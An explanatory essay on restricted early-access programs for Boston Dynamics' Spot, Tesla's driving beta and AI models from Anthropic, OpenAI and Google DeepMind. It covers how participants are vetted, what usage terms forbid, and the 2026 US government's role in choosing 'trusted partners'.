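# Restricted early-access programs as a safety tool for robots, drones and AI models

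## What a restricted early-access program is and what it is meant to do

In a restricted early-access program, a product's maker chooses a limited group to use the product before everyone else, or instead of everyone else. Software companies have released unfinished software this way for decades. Since 2019, makers of robots, driver-assistance software and AI models have done the same. Many of them give safety as a reason, because a few known users can do little damage and the maker can fix problems before a public release. Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, leased its four-legged robot Spot to selected customers for about nine months before selling it to American businesses. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, kept its strongest model from the public and gave it to organizations that maintain or protect important software. In September 2026, OpenAI, the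 maker of ChatGPT, planned to limit access to the hacking-related features of its Astra model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

Broad release, by contrast, is when anyone who pays or signs up can use the product without individual approval. It is hard to tell whether the restricted period makes broad release safer, partly because makers run these programs for several reasons at once.

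### The four parts of a program

A restricted early-access program has a rule for selecting users, restrictions on what they may do, a way to observe what they do, and a rule for when the restrictions end.

The rule for selecting participants can be vague. In October 2020, Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, announced that a test version of its city-driving software would go first to "expert & careful drivers", but did not explain how Tesla would pick them, according to Engadget's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' beta releases to some drivers on October 20th* (2020). Other makers vet applicants by checking who they are and what they intend to do before granting access. Makers can also set use restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses. When OpenAI (2020) opened its GPT-3 language model to outside developers, it said that it would cut off anyone who used the model for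 harassment, spam or radicalization.

Observation varies a good deal by product. OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for suspicious activity in the requests it receives, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the announcement of its program for security professionals. Tesla told investors in a quarterly report, quoted by Tesmanian (2020), that its software would become more robust as the company collected data. The maker of a robot that works on a customer's site may depend on what the customer chooses to report.

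The rule for ending the restriction tends to be the least specific part. Lokmat Times' *Tesla launches 'Full Self Driving' beta to select drivers* (2020) reported that more owners would get the software over time, which is hardly a rule. Anthropic came closer to setting a test in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the April program, which tied wider release of models this capable to progress on safeguards. Safeguards are measures built into or around a model that refuse, block, reroute or flag harmful requests. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the condition, and two months later it decided that it had.

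A restriction can also end country by country. American businesses could buy Spot from June 2020, and Boston Dynamics extended sales to the EU, the United Kingdom and Canada that September (*Spot now available for purchase in the European Union*, 2020).

### Releases that look similar

In an open beta, the product is unfinished but anyone may join. OpenAI launched ChatGPT this way in November 2022, as a "research preview" open to anyone who created an account. Because the maker does not select users, the product is exposed to the general public, including people who mean harm.

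A rollout to a random share of users is small, like a restricted program, but it is informative because those users resemble the rest. Google's Play store, for example, lets an app developer send an update to a few percent of users, picked at random, before everybody gets it. The crash rate among them is a fair estimate of the crash rate to come. A restricted program cannot support such an estimate because the maker chose its vetted users for being unlike the general public. Judging the public by that group is an error known as a selection effect.

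Some waitlists and staged launches only match demand to supply. Anthropic staged access to its Fable 5 model on subscription plans at the public release in June 2026 because it expected heavy and unpredictable demand, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In practice, programs often ration supply and select users at the same time. Boston Dynamics had few robots to hand out in 2019 and looked for businesses with interesting uses for them, according to Neowin's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot is now on sale*. Tesla later ran a queue with a selection rule. Owners who had bought the software option, which cost $10,000 in the United States, drove for seven days while the car scored their braking, turning and following distance, as Jack Quick reported for CarExpert.

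Makers also ask experts to try to break a product. Before the Fable 5 release, Anthropic brought in outside red teams, groups that look for a system's weaknesses, and ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for the flaws they find. Participants in an early-access program instead use the product for their own work, and whatever the maker learns about safety is a by-product.

Permanent access tiers work like restricted programs but do not end. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals. Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic may withdraw their access. A restricted program can also become a permanent tier. Anthropic never planned to make the April model itself generally available, and in October 2026 it began moving the members of that model's restricted program to the highest of the three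 levels.

Restricted tiers vary widely in how much they differ from the public product. In August 2026, OpenAI offered vetted cyber defenders two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In testing, the model reserved for Red responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the version in Blue responded to 2%, barely more than the ordinary model's 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

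### Four purposes

One purpose is to learn about both misuse, where a person intends harm, and failure modes, where the product goes wrong although nobody intends harm. Google DeepMind gave a model for controlling two-armed robots to "trusted testers" to understand its "usage and safety profile" (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*). OpenAI gave a similar reason for starting GPT-3 in a private beta in 2020, saying it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology.

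Restricted early-access programs are also meant to limit harm while little is known about a system. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic said it decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities.

The programs of 2026 added a third aim, which was to give defenders time to use a capability before attackers have it. Anthropic called this a "head start" in *Claude Project Glasswing*. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in, so it matters who gets it first. The advantage is also temporary, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI likewise described the window for defenders as narrowing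 when it expanded Daybreak.

Early-access programs also serve makers' commercial interests. In 2019, Michael Perry, Boston Dynamics' vice president for business development, told reporters that the company was asking early users "what do you think spot can do for you that’s valuable?" (Research Career, *Robot dog ready for market*). OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model, listing income first and the ability to respond to misuse third. Fortune (2021) observed that Tesla's testers had paid for the feature they were testing and then advertised it for free with hours of video.

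The newer programs for defenders also have a commercial side. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and listed prices for continued use afterwards. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access over six months and invited security companies to build its models into their products. Such subsidies can both strengthen a hospital's defenses and win a customer, and outsiders can't tell how much of a subsidy serves each purpose.

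A program that achieves one of these purposes may still fail at the others. If a robot maker leases ten machines to ten careful engineering firms and a year passes without an incident, the maker has limited harm but learned almost nothing about careless or hostile owners. If a stranger gets into a restricted hacking model through a partner's account, the head start may be lost, but the maker may learn more about misuse in that week than in the months before.

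Anthropic's June release is a real example of the same gap. Members of its program received Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while the public received Fable 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards in place. The members' work cannot show whether a determined stranger could get around those safeguards, no matter how many software flaws they repair, because the members never faced them. A full order book is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that people want the product.

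Over seven years, the stated purposes of six prominent programs shifted from finding uses for a product toward getting ahead of attackers. The Next Web's *Boston Dynamics makes 4-legged robot ‘Spot’ available for lease to developers* (2019) gives the date of the first program, and Boston Dynamics (2020) gives its size. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives the size OpenAI set for its own program.

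| Program | Began | Size where known | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot Early Adopter Program (Boston Dynamics) | September 2019 | Over 150 robots by June 2020 | Find out what customers could use the robot for | Boston Dynamics; Research Career |
| GPT-3 private beta (OpenAI) | June 2020 | Not stated | Explore strengths and limits, respond to misuse, earn revenue | OpenAI |
| Driving-software beta (Tesla) | October 2020 | "A small number" of drivers at first | Collect data and fix software bugs | Engadget; Tesmanian; Lokmat Times |
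| Gemini Robotics On-Device trusted testers (Google DeepMind) | June 2025 | "A select group" | Understand use and safety, gather feedback | Parada |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as planned in April 2026 | Strengthen defenders while preventing misuse | OpenAI |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | April 2026 | About 50 organizations, then about 150 more from June 2026 | Find and fix flaws in critical software ahead of attackers | Anthropic |

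### Hosted models and sold machines

How much a maker can do about a bad user depends heavily on where the product runs. Most of the AI models in these programs run on the provider's computers, or on those of a cloud company that works with it, and customers reach them over the internet. Developers usually do so through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets an answer back. The customer never holds a copy of the model, and every request goes through the provider, which can log, filter or refuse it and can close the account. In 2020, OpenAI gave this control as one reason for offering GPT-3 through an API, since a developer can no longer adjust anyone's access to a model after publishing it for download.

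An episode in June 2026 showed how quickly a developer can cut off access to a model. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 that evening and was unavailable at 9:59.

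A provider can single out users only by what it knows about them. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. General access to Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

Hosting a model can let its developer observe how people use it, but does not guarantee this. In April 2026, OpenAI warned that it may know less about who is using a model and why when requests come through another company's platform, and that it may limit access for customers whose data it does not retain. In June, Anthropic responded to a similar problem by requiring that data from its most capable models be kept for 30 days, on outside platforms as well as its own.

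Once a robot or drone is sold, the buyer has both the hardware and the software. The maker can refuse repairs and updates, or sue, but if the machine works without a connection to the maker, none of these steps will immediately stop it from walking or flying. A lease gives the maker more control, because the maker still owns the machine and can demand it back, though someone has to collect it. Tesla's beta falls between these cases, because the company sold the cars but delivered the test software as an update.

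Some AI models are also hard for their makers to cut off. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics On-Device to run on the robot itself without a data network, which helps where connections are slow or absent. It also means the company can't disable the model by blocking its network access.

### The safety argument in six claims

The argument that restricted access makes a product safer combines six claims, each of which can fail separately:

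1. The chosen users are less likely than the public to misuse the product.
2. The terms forbid the uses that matter.
3. The maker notices breaches and stops them.
4. Access stays with the chosen users.
5. The maker can tell from what happens in the group what will happen after broad release.
6. The maker acts on what it learns before broad release.

The restricted period is safe if the users behave, the terms cover the right things, the maker stops breaches and nobody else gets in. These four conditions do not make the later release safer, because the maker could still ship an unchanged product on the date it had planned. The later release benefits only if the group's experience also applies to the public and leads the maker to repair something, add a safeguard or wait. In a permanent tier, where no broad release of the same access is due, only the first four conditions matter.

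Careful selection also makes it harder to learn about misuse, because the people chosen are those who seem least likely to attempt it. A maker that wants to know what hostile users will do needs other sources, such as red teams. Selection interferes less with learning about failure modes, because a robot with a software fault can fall down the stairs even with a careful operator.

The two largest programs of 2026 took different sides in a related dispute over how large the group should be. Anthropic at first admitted only about 40 organizations beyond its launch partners because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely. OpenAI set out to admit thousands of people, a contrast that Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) drew at the time. OpenAI argued that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that identity checks and other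 evidence of trust could determine who got access. A larger group protects more systems and lets the maker see a wider range of behavior, but it also contains more accounts that someone could steal or share, and the maker knows less about each person in it.

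## How participants are chosen

The safety argument starts with the claim that the chosen users are less likely than the public to misuse the product. How far that is true depends on what the maker checks. Boston Dynamics asked customers what they wanted a robot for, Anthropic looked for organizations with much to protect, and OpenAI checks identity documents. Since June 2026, the US government has also influenced who gets the strongest American AI models first.

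### Asking about the intended use

Under its lease program, Boston Dynamics provided Spot robots to customers who wanted them to monitor construction sites, inspect energy facilities or perform in theme parks, according to a June 2020 Associated Press story carried by Gadgets 360. Michael Perry told the AP that the company had turned down someone who wanted Spot for a haunted house, because "it frames the robot in a negative context." He told a similar story in Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot* the following February, but said the reason was that a jump scare fell outside the company's terms. He dated that refusal to two or three months earlier, after the AP story, so either two haunted houses had asked or he had the date wrong.

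A haunted house poses little danger, and the refusal protected the robot's image at least as much as anyone's safety. The case was also easy to judge because the customer described the plan openly.

The Brooklyn art collective MSCHF gave Boston Dynamics more trouble. By Perry's account, MSCHF approached the company about a project, and Perry suggested having a few Spots paint pictures in a gallery. The group said the idea was interesting and "then they disappeared." They later returned with a plan to mount a paintball gun on the robot and let strangers steer it over the internet. Boston Dynamics objected, but MSCHF had bought its Spot outright, for about $75,000, and went ahead with its preparations. The episode shows that discussing intended use achieves little once a customer can get the product without the maker's approval. It doesn't count against the selection of the earlier leaseholders,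 because by then any American business could order the robot.

Daniel Greenberg, MSCHF's head of strategy, complained that everyone with early access to Spot had done "cute, normalizing things" with it. This is roughly what one would expect when a company chooses customers based on what they plan to do.

Google DeepMind publicly stated fewer requirements. Developers who wanted Gemini Robotics On-Device could sign up for the trusted tester program, but Parada gave no criteria for choosing among them. The choice of testers matters more here than it would for a hosted model, because a developer can teach this model a new task with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations and then run it on the robot without a network connection. Google may never learn what a tester later taught the robot to do, regardless of what the tester wrote on the sign-up form.

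Evidence of how applicants behave is harder to fake than a description of their project. Tesla's driver score, for instance, was based on a week of an applicant's driving, though a reckless driver can probably drive carefully for that long.

### Choosing organizations with the most to protect

Anthropic invited organizations to join Project Glasswing based on who it thought would suffer most from an attack. In June 2026, it estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The organizations it added that month work in more than 15 countries and filled gaps in the first group, which had few members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members are companies or nonprofits whose software many other organizations rely on.

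This rule selects the users who can do the most good with a model that discovers software flaws. It measures trustworthiness only indirectly. A company that runs a power grid has strong reasons to keep a hacking tool under control and would have a lot to lose in a scandal. But it also employs thousands of people, and inviting the company doesn't vet them individually. Anthropic required each new organization to meet security requirements before it got access, which should make it harder for outsiders to steal a login, though an employee with a grudge would already have one.

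Choosing members by hand is also slow. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools for cyber defense, but after two months it had picked about 200. It planned to reach many more through its Cyber Verification Program.

### Checking identity and profession

OpenAI took applications for Trusted Access for Cyber from its launch in February 2026. Individuals went through an automated identity check, and organizations could enter through a limited partnership. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the two regular routes available by April. Individual researchers could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team. Both routes led to models that refuse less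 often when a request could serve attack as well as defense.

People who could also show that they worked in cyber defense could apply for higher tiers. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer requests and has extra skills, such as analyzing software without its source code. OpenAI released it first to a limited number of security vendors, organizations and researchers, so most members of the program would not start with its riskiest tool.

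OpenAI's form for companies covers the organization, the contact person, any existing relationship with OpenAI and the planned use. The person who signs must attest that the answers are accurate and promise to report any change. A government-issued identity document and basic facts about the company are then checked. A separate tier for government work is open only to users who support an approved government mission or protected infrastructure.

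These checks do different jobs:

- An identity check deters people who need to stay anonymous, and it makes it harder for someone whom OpenAI has banned to come back under another name. It does nothing against a person with a real passport, a clean record and bad intentions.
- An attestation stops almost nobody who is willing to lie. Its value comes later, because a false answer gives OpenAI grounds to end the customer's access.
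- Proof of professional work is the most demanding, since a history of finding and repairing software flaws takes years to build. It also shuts out capable newcomers who have no such history yet.

When a company holds the account, it does part of the vetting itself and may give access only to staff with a valid need for it. OpenAI therefore relies on the judgment of hundreds of employers, who presumably vary in how carefully they vet staff. OpenAI tells applicants on the form that it does not expect the measures to prevent every misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

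### What vetting can achieve in numbers

Vetting can stop most misusers but turn away far more honest applicants, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 1 in 1,000 intends misuse, which makes 100 misusers and 99,900 honest applicants. If vetting rejects 90% of the misusers and mistakenly rejects 10% of the honest applicants, it admits 10 misusers and 89,910 honest users. It stops 90 misusers and turns away 9,990 honest people, or 111 for each misuser stopped.

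The odds that an admitted user is a misuser follow from a simple rule:

odds among the admitted = odds among applicants × (share of misusers who pass ÷ share of honest applicants who pass)

Here the odds that an admitted user is a misuser are 1/999 × 0.1/0.9, or 1/8,991, so an admitted user is about one-ninth as likely to be a misuser as an applicant was. If the applicants resemble the public, even a weak check makes the chosen users safer than the public, as long as it admits a smaller share of misusers than of honest people. But ten people with bad intentions still have a capability that the maker thought too dangerous for general release.

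A maker can screen more strictly, but it then rejects far more honest applicants for each additional misuser it keeps out. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical check that rejects 99% of misusers and half of the honest applicants.

| Vetting | Misusers admitted | Honest users admitted | Honest applicants turned away | Turned away per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99,900 | 0 | – |
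| Rejects 90% of misusers, 10% of honest applicants | 10 | 89,910 | 9,990 | 111 |
| Rejects 99% of misusers, 50% of honest applicants | 1 | 49,950 | 49,950 | 505 |

Going from the middle row to the last stops nine more misusers but turns away another 39,960 honest people, or 4,440 for each additional misuser stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on the product. One person with a strong hacking model might shut down a hospital, while a researcher the maker refuses can usually still use the ordinary model. But if that researcher maintains a program that millions of people use, its flaws may remain unfixed for longer.

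The size of the group can matter more than the quality of the vetting. If the maker picked 200 people at random from the same applicants and checked none of them, it could expect 0.2 misusers and would have an 18% chance of admitting at least one. The 90% check lowers that chance to about 2%. Most of the drop from 100 misusers to almost none comes from admitting so few people. A small program that passes without an incident would therefore probably have done so without any vetting.

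However, a program that admits organizations may reach many more people than it has participating organizations. If 200 organizations each gave a model to 50 employees, 10,000 people would have access, and at the misuse rate for vetted users, about one of them would misuse it.

The example also makes two assumptions that favor the maker. First, it assumes that each misuser applies only once. Someone who can try three times under different names, with a 10% chance each time, has about a 27% chance of getting in. If all 100 misusers did this, about 27 would get in instead of 10. Checking identity documents is useful mainly because it makes repeated attempts harder. Second, the example assumes that all misusers are equally dangerous, but those who get past a check are likely to be the patient and well-funded ones. Stopping 90% of misusers could therefore prevent much less than 90% of the harm.

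When Anthropic and OpenAI announced these expansions, neither said how many applicants it had refused or how often admitted users had broken the rules. An outsider would need those figures to calculate what the vetting achieved.

### Selection by government

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use it. But OpenAI described them as a group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government," as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Sharing the names doesn't necessarily mean the government could reject any of them, so the two accounts leave it unclear who chose the participants.

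Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but also cited uncertainty about the model as a reason for a phased release. The administration cleared a broad launch within two weeks. On the same day in June, it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, after the suspension earlier that month.

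The formal basis for this kind of selection is President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2. It directed several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The developer and the government could then jointly select "trusted partners" for early access. The stated purpose of choosing these partners is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order includes no test that a company could use to judge whether it qualifies. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

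Critics doubted that denial almost immediately. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime and cited the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the plans, that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for every partner, including those in programs like Glasswing. A White House official answered that the government does not approve releases and that companies alone decide their "timing and scope," a claim that fits the text of the order better than the events of June.

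The rules are still secret. The administration completed the framework by August 1 and showed it to selected technology companies, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Smaller and open-source developers mostly did not see it. More than 25 organizations from the political left and right then asked the White House to publish it. That same month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner program as perhaps one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America, and companies were unsure how to join.

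In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) observed that the trusted-partner title still had no established criteria, so nobody could properly assess who was eligible. Reed's *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (2026) reported on November 1 that the White House cyber office had refused to release any of its 30 records on the framework in a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government documents. The office cited national security among its reasons.

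One argument for letting a government choose participants is that it has intelligence about foreign agents and front companies that no AI developer has. Those are the misusers most likely to pass an ordinary identity check. Some secrecy may also be justified, because a published list of tests helps an impostor prepare for them. That concern is weaker for some criteria than for others. The Federation of American Scientists proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, publish criteria based on an applicant's function. Publishing a rule that partners must operate a power grid or a water system, for example, would help an impostor very little, and the government could still keep its background checks secret.

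Without public criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government's choices track the risk of misuse. Nationality seems to play some part. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the White House was restricting European governments' access to the most advanced models, and that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House wanted US reviewers to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute did, "because they're American companies." Five months earlier, OpenAI had given the institute GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate. Such a rule may protect an American lead, but a British government laboratory is unlikely to misuse the models, and the delay means one of the few expert outside testers starts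 looking for problems later.

### Objections about who is left out

Many people object that these programs favor large firms. The participant list in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) supports this objection. Of the 17 companies it names, eight are banks or asset managers, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and most of the others are well-known technology or security companies. These firms already have large security teams. A rural hospital with one technician needs the help more but is unlikely to have an account representative at OpenAI.

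The makers' best reply is that when a company repairs a flaw in an operating system or a network router, every hospital that installs the update benefits without using the model. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to its cybersecurity grant program, whose first recipients were four smaller security firms. It said it would use objective criteria so that legitimate defenders of all sizes could qualify. Anthropic added water and healthcare organizations in its second group of participants.

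I would expect this reply to hold for flaws in widely used products.

Giving vendors early access does less for a hospital whose weak point is an old custom system or a badly configured server, because no vendor will find that problem for the hospital. The June executive order reflects this limitation. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

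Anthropic's first choices drew criticism for leaving out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical systems in the United States. In April 2026, CISA reportedly had no access to Claude Mythos Preview, while the National Security Agency was already using it. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* recounted both reports, which came from Axios, and noted that the full list of Glasswing members was not public. Leaving CISA out did nothing to lower the risk, since it is hard to think of a user less likely to misuse the model. CISA also needs to know what attacks to prepare for. The omission can still be defended, because Anthropic wanted organizations that maintain important code and can repair it, and CISA mostly advises and coordinates others.

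Favoritism is a more serious problem when the government chooses participants, because a company that dislikes OpenAI's choices can go to Anthropic, but the same administration has influence over both. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, objected in June that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model," with no law, process or oversight. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gave the hypothetical example of an administration that uses secret rules to name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, without having to disclose it.

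The White House replies that participation is voluntary and that companies decide. Even OpenAI, which went along with the request, said that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default." The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, but asks for disclosure and court review. Disclosure and review would also help with safety. Companies that get in through connections may be no more careful than the applicants they displaced, and a published rule with a right of appeal would at least let someone notice.

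## What the terms forbid, and what counts as a weapon

Even careful users need rules about what they may do with the product, so the second claim in the safety argument is that the terms forbid the uses that matter. Boston Dynamics lists what a Spot customer must not do, while OpenAI describes what a security team may do with its less restricted models and forbids everything else.

### The Spot contracts

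Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), a customer must not use the robot, and must make sure that nobody else uses it:

- "as a weapon" or "to enable any weapon"
- "intentionally to harm or intimidate any person or animal"
- for an illegal or "ultra-hazardous" purpose
- in a home or other consumer setting, unless the use is structured
- in a place that would contaminate it beyond what water and mild soap can wash off
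- in ways that damage it or depart from its user guide

The rules on soap and user guides mostly protect the machine and the people who repair it. The rules on weapons, harm and intimidation deal with misuse, but the lease defines none of those words. A rifle is plainly a weapon, but a paintball gun or a stun grenade is harder to classify. It is also unclear whether a robot "enables" a weapon only by carrying or firing it, or also by showing an officer where to aim.

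The ban on ultra-hazardous uses is even less clear. The lease describes these as activities in which use or malfunction could reasonably be expected to cause severe injury, death or major damage. It forbids them but also provides that a customer who goes ahead anyway does so "at your own risk" and must cover Boston Dynamics' legal costs. Sending the robot into a room with an armed hostage-taker might well fit the description, yet Boston Dynamics promotes Spot to police for dangerous situations.

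Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) have the same date and nearly the same wording about weapons, but list weapon use among the things that void the warranty. Under a later clause, the buyer promises to avoid these uses, and anyone who breaks the promise does so at their own risk. This is still a ban, because the buyer's software license also ends if the robot is used as a weapon, but a buyer could mistake it for a warning about repair bills.

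Buyers, unlike leaseholders, also agree to follow the company's ethical principles when using the robot. Under those principles, Boston Dynamics refuses to work with anyone who wants to use its robots as "weapons or autonomous targeting systems." Since the principles mostly describe what the company will do, it is unclear what a buyer promises by accepting them. Boston Dynamics also describes its terms of use there as prohibiting "targeting," but the weapon clauses of both contracts don't include that word.

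The rules seem to have been shorter in 2019. In WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics’ Spot The Robot Dog*, Michael Perry said that leases barred uses that would "physically harm or intimidate people." Boston Dynamics' statement in Gizmodo's *U.S. Police Already Using ‘Spot’ Robot From Boston Dynamics* left out "physically," which matters because a robot can frighten people without touching them. Neither description mentioned animals or a separate ban on enabling weapons.

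Gizmodo also described the agreement under which the Massachusetts State Police borrowed a Spot from August 7 to November 5, 2019. It barred the police from photographing the robot. This ban had no obvious safety benefit, and it made the trial harder for the public to follow. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, had to request police records to learn about the trial. Kade Crockford, who directs the group's technology program, wanted the police to have a policy on robots, but the request turned up none.

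Boston Dynamics now requires police and other public safety users in the United States to adopt a use policy for Spot and publish its provisions before the first robot arrives. They must also take the company's basic training course and review a communications strategy with the company. The policy "should address issues such as privacy, surveillance, civil rights, and weaponization," but the contract does not specify what the policy should say about any of them, so a policy of using Spot to film every lawful demonstration would still count as addressing surveillance.

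The requirement also applies only in the United States. Kelly (2025) reports in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* that the Dutch Ministry of Defense and Italy's national police also use Spot. Boston Dynamics told her that it requires public safety customers to outline exactly how they will use the robot before it ships them one. These outlines may reveal a bad plan, but the public cannot read them.

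Crockford told WBUR that terms of service were "just insufficient" and that the state needed laws. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Kelly that the public can't rely on a company's goodwill. Their argument holds even if the terms are perfectly worded, because the maker or a successor can rewrite them for the next customer. The contract is also between the maker and the police, so a resident whom the police film or frighten with the robot has no part in it.

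### Approved uses in place of forbidden ones

Companies that join Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak, accept an addendum to their ordinary contract. Under it, they may use the program only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes," and only through their own staff. A use must meet all three conditions in the quoted phrase. A bank that broke into a thief's server to delete stolen customer records might call this defensive, but it would not be authorized.

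The addendum also bans "cyber abuse," which includes unauthorized access, malware, stealing passwords or data, tricking people into giving up secrets, evading detection and moving from one machine to the next inside a network. Honest testers do many of these things to find out whether an attacker could. OpenAI therefore exempts education, research, defense and authorized testing. The exemption does not cover work that makes real-world harm possible, attacks live systems without permission or gives an abuser usable help.

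In its help pages, OpenAI defines cyber abuse differently, as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. Work that could serve attack or defense counts as abuse if someone does it with malicious intent, without proper authorization or beyond the authorization they have. This definition is easier to apply than the addendum's because a customer can usually check who gave permission. But the addendum also counts help to any sanctioned organization as abuse, so a security firm that repaired such an organization's network with its full consent would break that rule without compromising any system.

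The difference between the Spot lease and OpenAI's addendum makes sense given what the products do. Boston Dynamics leased out early Spots partly to discover what customers could do with them, and a list of approved uses would have got in the way. The worst things a person could do with a walking robot are also fairly easy to describe. A hacking model serves both defenders and attackers, so a list of forbidden steps would rule out the work that the program exists to support. OpenAI therefore has to rely on purpose and permission.

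The two approaches also treat unforeseen uses differently. A Boston Dynamics customer may generally do anything the terms don't forbid, as long as it is legal and fits the user guide. A landlord who sent a Spot to patrol the corridors and film tenants, for example, might stay within the robot's lease if local privacy law allowed it. OpenAI's customers have to ask about any use it hasn't approved. Requiring approval is the safer default for a capability that could damage thousands of computers before anyone noticed, but much then depends on how broad words like "legitimate" are interpreted.

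OpenAI's *Usage Policies* apply in addition to the addendum. They forbid developing or using weapons, as well as intimidation and breaking into "another's system or property." An approved tester therefore has to avoid the forbidden uses and also keep to the approved ones.

The addendum also forbids customers to share their login credentials with third parties. Customers need OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the model's capabilities, since they could otherwise keep their passwords private and answer strangers' requests for a fee. Spot leases similarly forbid subleasing without consent. OpenAI makes an exception for its partner program, which lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build the capabilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. People whom OpenAI never approved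 can then benefit from the model, but only in the ways the partner's product allows.

The terms also bar government users from using their tier for offensive operations, sabotage or phishing, among other things. Without the ban on offensive operations, an intelligence agency with legal authority to break into a foreign server could argue that the work was "authorized." The tier excludes general corporate security and commercial product development as well. A defense contractor with access could use it to protect a military network within the approved scope, but not to check its own payroll system.

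### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics pledged in a letter not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. A few people had recently publicized robots they had armed. Axios printed the letter in full in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

Unlike a customer contract, the pledge limits what the makers themselves do. The six companies promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support anyone else who does. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk.

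The pledge does not bind buyers or require the signatories to put a weapon clause in their contracts, and it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. The companies acknowledged that their commitment was not enough on its own and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

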